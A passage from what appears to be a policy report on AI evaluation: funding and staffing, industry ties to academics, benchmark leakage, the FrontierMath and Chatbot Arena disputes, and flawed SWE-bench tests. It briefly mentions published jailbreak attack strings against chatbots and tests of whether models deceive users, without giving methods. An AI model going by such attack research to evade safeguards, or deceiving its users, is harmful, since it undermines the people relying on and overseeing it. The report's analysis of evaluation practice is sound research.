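| Government institute (UK AISI) | £100 million to start its predecessor, a government taskforce (2023) | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a cyber range (2026) | Own engineers, with help from a security company and the NCSC (2026) |
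| Independent evaluator (METR) | About $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) | Free use of companies' models (2026) | Researchers and full-time infrastructure staff (June 2026) |
| Frontier company | $50–100 million to train one frontier model, by Hugging Face's estimate (April 2026) | About 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing went to safety (July 2026) | The engineers who built the model |

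METR's $71 million is nearly 1,800 times HAL's $40,000, though this overstates the difference, because HAL's figure leaves out salaries and METR's is pledged money that may have to last several years and cover all of its work. The pledges are still much larger than METR's earlier round of donations, which its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put at about $17 million. Epoch AI is also well funded. Its *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 and another in July of $600,000, or 15 times what HAL spent, for computing alone.

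Universities can get some computing for free. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers can apply to the pilot for time on machines that federal agencies and companies provide. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, lends its cluster of graphics processors to safety researchers.

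Free processors are most useful for work on open-weight models and for tests that involve training. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics and biology datasets, takes about 960 hours on a high-end processor. That costs around $2,400 at commercial rates and nothing for a group with an allocation. The developers of Claude and GPT-6 Astra don't release the weights, so a university can't run those models on a borrowed processor and needs cash or credits to test them. NAIRR's company partners have offered some credits, but an award made months earlier may not cover tests of a new model that costs ten times as much per task.

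### Staff

HAL's model runs cost about as much as a year's stipend for one American doctoral student, so for many groups staffing is a bigger constraint than the cost of model runs. A National Science Foundation graduate fellowship paid $37,000 a year in 2025. The largest AI companies advertise research engineering jobs at several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Many researchers leave universities for industry. About 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to research by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson that Hugging Face cites. Those figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the share may well have changed. Universities now also lose people to non-profits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions hiring researchers from top PhD programmes. Some researchers stay in academia, including Sayash Kapoor, one of HAL's two lead authors, who is joining Berkeley.

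Universities find it particularly hard to keep engineers. METR gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors, but a university project typically has a grant for a few years and doctoral students who need to publish. Those students can't earn a doctorate by maintaining other people's software. When an API changes after the paper comes out, there may be nobody left to repair the benchmark.

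Free software makes up for part of this. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and a university group can use it alongside AISI's Inspect or HAL's harness. These tools save months of programming, but someone still has to notice when an agent fails because a browser crashed or a file was missing.

Universities employ specialists whom an AI company would have to hire by the hour. A medical school has doctors who can write realistic cases and recognise a dangerous answer, and a linguistics department may have native speakers of languages that automatic graders handle badly. Universities can also contribute methods. Hardy and colleagues based their analysis on generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people and set out in full in 1972. But companies employ good statisticians too, such as Miller, who wrote his paper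 on error bars at Anthropic.

### What stays cheap

Some agentic tests cost very little. HAL spent an average of $13 per evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, compared with more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. Question-and-answer benchmarks are usually even cheaper, as is research that can be done on small models. A group can also save money by reading 50 runs closely instead of paying for 5,000. That would not give a precise success rate, but it could show that agents were finding the answers online.

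The cheapest research reuses runs that somebody else has paid for. HAL published the complete records of its agents, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Ndzomga, one of HAL's co-authors, used its task-by-task results and those of Terminal-Bench, another agentic benchmark, for a study he wrote alone. Hardy and colleagues re-analysed more than 30,000 existing runs, which would have cost over $55,000 to repeat at HAL's average price.

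Such studies are possible only when the original evaluators release every agent's result on every task, but most publish only an overall score. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a single file with one row for each attempt, listing the agent, task, outcome, scaffold, model and date. The operators already have this information by the time they calculate the score.

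## Are academics freer to publish and more independent?

People claim that academics are freer to publish and more independent of the companies, but these two strengths do not always go together. A university group that has paid for its own runs can publish every result without asking anybody, while an embedded evaluator may have to make redactions that the developer requires. But a researcher who is free to publish anything may be hoping for a job at the company whose model she is testing. Another may have no ties to industry and still wait most of a year for a journal to print his results.

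### What reviewers and open data add

Before a conference or journal accepts a paper, a few other researchers review it and may ask for changes or recommend rejecting it. The most useful questions about an evaluation are often routine, such as how many times the team ran each task, which version of the model it used and how often the automatic grader was wrong. A company can publish a system card without satisfying any outside reviewer on these points.

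Peer review is an imprecise filter. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Reviewers now also use language models. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an estimate that these models may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences. At one of them, ICLR, AI-assisted reviews in 2024 gave higher scores, and borderline papers that received such a review were more likely to be accepted. A reviewer who uses ChatGPT to assess a paper about ChatGPT is relying partly on the product that the paper evaluates.

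Open data probably adds more than review does, because reviewers rarely rerun an experiment. HAL's published records let other researchers test its conclusions and answer questions its team did not ask. A second team that replicates the whole test can also catch mistakes the paper does not show, such as a scaffold that contains some of the benchmark's own examples.

Companies sometimes make this kind of checking possible too. OpenAI published the documentation for HealthBench, its set of health questions, and a Kenyan team used that documentation to criticise the test without running a model. According to Adan and colleagues, the team objected that HealthBench relied on expert opinion rather than stronger evidence, overlooked tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice.

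### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI found that the most capable model at any given time kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. Researchers usually submit papers to NeurIPS in May, hear back in late September and present in December. If every lead lasted seven weeks, the leading model would change two or three times before the decision and about four times before the presentation. Journals often take longer, and these timelines don't include the months of work before submission.

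Scores lose the most value from the delay, because someone choosing a model in December doesn't need to know which one was best in April. Methods and discoveries about the tests themselves stay useful much longer. HAL's finding that accuracy scores hide harmful failures would still be useful if every model in the study were retired. A failure rate is somewhere in between, since readers can learn from it which failures to look for in the next model, but not how often they will occur.

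Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, remove most of the publication delay. HAL, posted in October 2025, used prices from September. But readers of a preprint have to check it themselves. HAL's abstract overstated how often extra reasoning reduced accuracy, an error that a careful reviewer might have caught.

Even a preprint usually comes out too late to affect a model's release, whereas the company's system card comes out with the model. None of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to a commercial model before it went on sale, so their evidence arrived after the company had decided to release it.

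### New benchmarks and old ones

Academic careers tend to reward building a benchmark more than maintaining one. A new benchmark produces a paper that other researchers cite whenever they use the test. Correcting another team's answer key, or running an old test on new models, is harder to present as a discovery.

Funders can reinforce this. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for new benchmarks for language model agents. This produced useful work, including Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from Stanford that the British and American government institutes used in their pre-deployment tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But none of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to computing beyond the current project, which they would need to keep testing new models.

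### When the test leaks into training

Publishing a test lets anyone check it, but it can also put the answers into the next model's training data. This can happen without cheating if somebody posts the questions on a website, a company collects the page along with billions of others, and the model learns some of the answers. This may partly explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

Researchers can find out how much leakage matters by writing new questions that are as difficult as the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest showed little drop. A high score on a leaked test can therefore be partly due to memory, but isn't necessarily.

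Some benchmarks include a canary string in their files, an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for and filter out. This works only if people copy the string along with the questions and the developer looks for it. Keeping some questions private or replacing questions regularly is safer, though new questions are expensive.

A private test weakens the main advantage of academic work. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see, and they have to trust whoever holds the answers. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the questions with the full method, and release the rest once the test is too easy to be useful.

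### Findings that could do harm

Some results are dangerous to publish in full. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack strings before releasing the paper, but they still published the method. They argued that the technique was simple and that determined attackers would have found it anyway. This argument is reasonable for an attack on a chatbot, but much weaker for a laboratory protocol that a model has helped to improve.

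Government institutes haven't settled what to share either. According to UK AISI, members of the international network noted a tension between being open about methods and making worrying capabilities harder to reproduce. They thought the tension was probably smaller for harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, including what the tests cover, how evaluators ran them and how the results inform decisions. Academics could use the same approach, reporting how many questions they asked, who wrote them and how well human experts did, without publishing the questions.

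University ethics boards mostly protect people who take part in research, so they may never review a benchmark that involves no human participants. The researchers then decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish, though they also want to publish it.

### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known early attack on the idea that AI academics are independent, compared big technology companies with the tobacco industry. By 1986 the American tobacco industry's research council was boasting that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the work was good, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of tobacco on health, so the industry could benefit even if every scientist it funded was honest.

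There was less evidence about technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla found that from 2015 to 2019, every ethics workshop at NeurIPS except one had an organiser with a current or recent affiliation to a big technology company. The exception featured heads of AI from large banks. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies meant to distort research. Court cases had exposed the tobacco industry's intentions, but there was no comparable evidence for technology companies. They also admitted choosing tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, so the comparison is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for proving that technology companies distorted research.

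Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that academics depended on companies for more than grants. In her view, the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, not from scientific breakthroughs. Researchers who need those resources may avoid findings that could lead a company to cut off their access, even if nobody asks them to.

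### What newer studies measured

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that reported industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about half the papers.

These figures are a lower bound, because they miss funding that authors did not report, and free computing may not appear as funding. The data end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and NeurIPS is missing from the database. Industry-funded papers were about three times as likely to be highly cited as those with other funding. Companies may promote the work they pay for, or they may choose researchers who are already successful.

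A more detailed study covers social media research rather than AI evaluation. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether any author had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and counted only ties recent enough that the journal's rules required disclosure. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but readers could identify a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

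Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of industry funding and collaboration. But authors with three or more articles in these journals were likely to have ties, and those with six or more almost always did.

Peer review did not filter this out, because editors and reviewers had ties too. About a third of the academic editors had ties, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties. Of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had ties. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That estimate is rough, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few named ones.

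The study may also have missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. But its definition of a tie is broad. Someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as having a tie, even if the article is about Facebook.

### From ties to biased results

These studies show that industry ties are common and often undisclosed, but not that academics with ties report results more favourable to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closest, finding that ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that company money leads researchers to study users' behaviour rather than the product. But researchers who already studied users may have been more interested in working with the companies.

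Research in other fields gives more reason for concern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite consistent evidence that industry-linked studies lean towards the results industry prefers, often without fraud or interference. A company can support researchers whose methods tend to produce findings it likes. Similar bias could easily enter AI evaluations, because evaluators choose the prompts, the elicitation methods and the score that counts as alarming. The direction of the bias is harder to predict than in tobacco research, because AI companies can also benefit from alarming results.

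*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that, unlike in most other sciences, the companies that regulation might affect also generate and control the data that scientists need to study them. An academic who refuses a company's money may therefore still depend on the company for access to its model.

A direct test would be to give the same model and questions to groups with and without ties and compare what they report. Until somebody does this, a tie is a fair reason to check a result more carefully, but not to reject it.

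### Credits, shared staff and job offers

Free credits keep researchers dependent on the company that provides them. Adan and colleagues reviewed the programmes that gave African researchers computing or model access, and none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. A group that publishes findings embarrassing to OpenAI may therefore have to ask OpenAI for more credits a few months later. None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. However, Adan and colleagues do not report any provider cutting off a critic.

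Sometimes company staff join the academic team. Several OpenAI employees co-authored Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane that tests models on science questions and truthfulness in six African languages. OpenAI also supplied free credits, and the team tested its models alongside Anthropic's. In 2022 Young, Katell and Krafft criticised a related arrangement in which university researchers audited a company's hiring software. They pointed out that medicine and public health treat company-funded evaluations of the company's own products as a serious conflict of interest.

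An academic's hope of a job at an AI company is harder to measure than a grant from one. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026), writing with the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, reports that friends and colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies. Most academics who hope to follow them have nothing formal to disclose. A competing interests form may cover past employers, but it can't easily cover where someone would like to work.

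A few papers fully disclose their authors' ties to industry. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which analyses a benchmark from MLCommons, discloses that MLCommons, an industry association, paid its author's salary for the work. It also discloses that the author owns shares in Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. These ties don't make the analysis wrong, and disclosing them lets readers decide how closely to check it.

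*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist covering funding, free computing or model access, investments, past jobs and relatives who work for AI companies. According to the paper, a Swiss public grant paid for model access, which cost about $70. Accepting company credits instead would have saved very little money and created a tie to the company.

### The FrontierMath dispute

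In November 2024, Epoch AI, an independent evaluator and not a university group, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, many of them academics, and Epoch kept the problems private to keep them out of training data. The first version of the paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch added this on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

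Some contributors complained that they had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and accepted that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set for checking.

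The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This does not show that the earlier result was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 on a different set of problems and may have used more computing power.

The secrecy still did damage, because readers who can't examine the problems need to know who paid for them and who else has a copy. It also denied the mathematicians the chance to decide whether they wanted to write problems for OpenAI.

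A university would not necessarily have handled this better. A journal would have asked the authors to name their funder, whereas a preprint server generally doesn't require a competing interests form. But academics often leave these forms incomplete, as the social media study found, and a university could sign the same kind of contract. The better protection is to refuse any contract that hides the funder, and to tell contributors who is paying before they start.

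### Two ways to judge independence

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a California law, passed in September 2026, under which a state agency can designate organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. The agency will soon have to decide which organisations count as independent.

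One possible standard, AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues published through the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must be free to send the model any query and, ideally, to see its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and try again, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Apollo Research's three days with Astra would probably be too short. A university group using a public API would do well on control but might not have enough computing power.

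AEF-1 judges a single evaluation. It does not ask whether the group could do another one next year, which is what Adan and colleagues set out to assess. Their framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence, and its most useful step is to divide power into two parts. Design authority means deciding which harms to test, with which tasks and scoring rules. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs. The combinations look like this:

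| Arrangement | Who controls the design? | Who controls the infrastructure? | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the project ran no models | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | 0 (seen only in joint tests) |

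### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately from public documents, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

African teams that controlled only the design of their work were at most partly independent, while the two that were highly independent also controlled their resources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a foundation grant to study how much data a speech recognition system needs for two African languages. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

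Money was not always the obstacle. A team in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to train a system that reads fetal ultrasound scans, and tested it on scans from hospitals in five African countries. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, but none of them with design or analysis.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the main finding is partly true by definition, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. The classification also looks uneven in places. Their rule treats free credits from a provider as partial control of the infrastructure. They apply it to Lelapa AI, which used Microsoft credits to train and test its own model, but they class the infrastructure as external for three benchmarks that relied heavily on credits. This may be justified, because those benchmarks also depended on other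 organisations' models or computers, but a second team could have decided differently.

The two highly independent projects worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, so no outside developer could withdraw access. Uhura, which tested commercial models through the companies' APIs, reached only partial independence. By this standard, most university groups that study closed frontier models, including those in rich countries, would probably fall under dependent innovation too, because the developer can retire the model even if a grant pays for the API calls.

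### Three international joint tests

To check whether the pattern was unique to Africa, Adan and colleagues also recorded what each of the ten members of the government institutes' network did in its three published joint tests. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The second, in February 2025, tested two open-weight models on more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and also covered cybersecurity. The third was the July 2025 test of agents.

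The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Among the others, Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so only in the third. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. Four institutes contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them with no record of running a model.

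The pilot report names only its three leaders, so 7 of the 29 entries contain no information about what the institute did. The two later exercises also appear among the 12 African projects, so the joint tests do not independently confirm the African findings.

Adan and colleagues suggest that the scoring tools worked worst for the languages of participants with the least control. That fits the poor scoring of Kiswahili in the third exercise, where automatic scorers disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases overall, depending on the scorer. It fits the second exercise less well, because the highest rate of disagreement there, 18.9%, was for Japanese, and Japan had helped to lead that exercise. Lack of control may make such errors harder to fix, but it does not seem to be their main cause.

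### Pressures on other evaluators

Independent evaluators have more to lose than most professors if a company or funder turns against them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable support for independent evaluation unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* warns that the same donors often support both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, so opponents can accuse the policy groups of trying to win business for their friends.

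Leicht also thinks evaluators have an incentive to favour alarming findings, because these get attention. A headline saying that a model *could* deceive its users is almost as striking if the model did so in 1% of tests as in 50%. Academics have this incentive too, since frightening papers attract citations and reporters. But a professor with a permanent post can publish a dull result and keep her salary, whereas a small non-profit may need striking findings to show its donors.

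Government staff don't depend on companies or donors for their pay, but they work to political instructions. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines for AI security and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST says CAISI takes part in the international network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A CAISI scientist might find it awkward to report that a Chinese model was safer than its American rivals, whereas a university researcher could post the same finding immediately.

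That freedom is less secure for doctoral students and researchers on short contracts, who do much of the work and will soon need jobs. Permanent professors have the most protection, but if AI research resembles social media research, the most prominent of them are also the most likely to have industry ties. A regulator could probably find plenty of academics without such ties if it looked beyond the most prominent ones.

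## Who is best placed to check the tests themselves?

Universities look well suited to checking whether AI tests measure what people use them to measure. The work needs little privileged access, since anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, answer key and scoring rule. Psychologists and education researchers, many of them at universities, have also spent decades working out how to test abilities that nobody can observe directly. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, the Oxford academics Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. But academics also write many of the faulty tests, and companies and non-profits have found some of the most serious faults.

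### When a score does not support the claim

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to judge whether tests of things like personality measured what they claimed to. AI researchers have the same difficulty with tests of "reasoning" and "safety". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task meant to require that ability, and a metric for scoring the answers. A benchmark can fail at any of these points even if the score is calculated correctly.

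One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 95% and concludes that its model can reason. The score shows that the model gets these problems right, but not how. A researcher could write new problems of the same difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic. If the model solves only 85% of them, about ten points of the original score probably came from having seen the old problems or close copies. The researcher could then reword the new problems without changing the maths. If the score drops again, to 75%, the model also depends on familiar phrasing. Giving the model a calculator would show how many of the remaining mistakes were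 in arithmetic.

These figures are invented, but Bean and colleagues recommend checks of this kind. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths. It is a mistake to treat a score on maths problems as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

The choice of questions can also mislead. Students take AIME, an American maths competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do very well on it and still struggle with larger numbers.

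### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean's team, led from the University of Oxford, examined how often researchers who build benchmarks deal with such problems. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out clearly unsuitable papers, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Each introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported how language models did on it.

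One reviewer answered a set of questions about each paper, and a second person sorted the answers into standard categories. For 46 of the papers, the team had another reviewer repeat the work. Average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Experts therefore disagreed fairly often about the same paper, so the percentages are only approximate.

The table sets the team's eight recommendations beside its findings and what an outsider would need to check each point.

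| Recommendation | What the review found | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% gave a definition | The paper |
| Measure only that | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can itself be hard for a model | Test items and ordinary access to models |
| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain | Test items and an account of how the authors chose them |
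| Admit the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from other benchmarks | The earlier benchmarks |
| Prepare for leaked answers | No overall figure | Training data, or new questions for a partial check |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | Results for every task |
| Analyse the errors | No overall figure | Models' full answers |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% offered evidence | The paper |

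Where the benchmarks defined what they were testing, almost half of the definitions were contested, as happens with words like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on matching an exact answer.

The article itself contains minor errors. It first reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only conveniently available data and that another 27.0% did so in part, but later gives 27.0% as the total. This doesn't affect the main conclusion that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

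These were mostly academic benchmarks because the review left out tests that companies had released without peer review. It therefore can't show whether companies' own benchmarks are better or worse. The review is good evidence that university researchers can find weaknesses across a whole field using public documents. But all 445 papers had passed peer review, so other experts had seen the same weaknesses and accepted the papers anyway.

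### Comparing tests with one another

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two older checks from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, requires scores on two tests of the same ability to rise and fall together. The second, discriminant validity, requires a test's scores to correlate more strongly with tests of the same ability than with tests of other abilities. If models' scores on a new reasoning test have a correlation of 0.5 with other reasoning tests but 0.9 with a test of factual recall, the new test probably measures mostly recall.

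A university can do this work with few resources because it can start from published scores. The reliability study by Hardy and colleagues, also from 2026, reused existing runs in a similar way. However, the method is harder to apply to AI models than to people. The strongest models tend to be better at nearly everything, so even tests of different abilities can correlate. A psychologist can also recruit thousands of people, whereas a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Scores on two tests may also agree only because the answers to both have leaked.

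### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an alternative to fixed lists of questions. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. If models A and B have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)). A should win 64% of the time with a lead of 100 points, and slightly less than 52% of the time with a lead of 11 points.

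*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, questions the leaderboard's construct validity. It argues that votes measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model performs in long tasks with real consequences. This objection matters if people treat the leaderboard as a ranking of general ability, but much less if they want to know which chatbot users like.

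Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected instead, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that the site treated developers unequally. They combined data on about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. The other five, including Sayash Kapoor of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had university posts. The paper discloses Cohere's stake and explains that the study began because staff had noticed that one of the company's open-weight models appeared less often than commercial rivals.

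Because Cohere was a competitor, the team also had evidence that few academics could have collected. Cohere had private data from the Arena about its own models, and it could submit models as an experiment. But the team gathered some of its evidence by using the public site, as anyone could have done.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies were testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names and did not have to publish the scores. It identified 27 such models from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google. It found none from academic labs. The more versions a company tests, the better the chance that one of them scores well through luck.

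The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. Over the whole period, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. The data may help them, because developers can train on the prompts that visitors type. When Singh's team trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also largely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, though it listed only 47 as retired.

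### What the Arena disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The response also confirmed that the site shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

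Part of the disagreement was about which models count as open. The organisers objected to the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data and put the figure at 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, which is close to the organisers' figure.

The more important dispute is over how much a company gains from testing many versions. Singh's team submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. LMArena replied, correctly, that the 17-point gap was ordinary statistical noise, since each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so noise alone can move a model several places.

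Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report two incompatible results. In one place ten versions raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another 20 versions raise it by about 50. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. The first result would therefore need a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27.

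LMArena objected that the team had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and predicted that the gain would vanish as new votes arrived. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, describes a simulation of identical models, whose scores differ only by luck, whereas companies test versions that are different. When Singh's team tested two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between.

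The Arena's organisers see nothing wrong with a company using the site to find its best model. That is reasonable if the model is better, but a company with 27 attempts has more chances to produce a model that voters prefer than a company with one. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the organisers' first response did not address the unpublished scores. He thought hiding them encouraged companies to game the leaderboard and kept useful information from the public.

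The organisers later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would help correct for luck, but readers still wouldn't see how the other versions did. The evidence for private testing and unequal sampling is strong, partly because the organisers confirmed both, but the evidence that private testing greatly inflated scores is much weaker.

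NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later in 2025. The conference abstract no longer names Meta, and refers instead to "one provider" that tested 27 versions.

### From Berkeley project to company

The Arena started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In May 2025 LMArena, the company behind it, raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses that September. By January 2026 it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

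The company may therefore have paying customers among the developers it ranks. LMArena (2026) said it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others, and that its annualised sales had passed $30 million. It publishes its ranking software and some of its data, and has kept a public log of changes to its method since September 2025. These safeguards are useful, but outsiders also need the unpublished results to check for favouritism.

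A benchmark that begins at a university may not stay independent of the industry. The Arena began at the University of California, and UC Investments, which manages the university's money, helped lead both of the Arena's funding rounds, so the university system now has a financial interest in the Arena's success.

### SWE-bench and its flawed tests

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. A Princeton-led team built it in 2023 from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a report of a fault or missing feature, along with the code from before a programmer addressed it, and has to write a fix. It must then pass every one of a set of hidden tests, which check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken.

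OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct fixes and that some problem descriptions were too vague. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies soon used widely to report their models' coding ability.

By early 2026, progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were to blame, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

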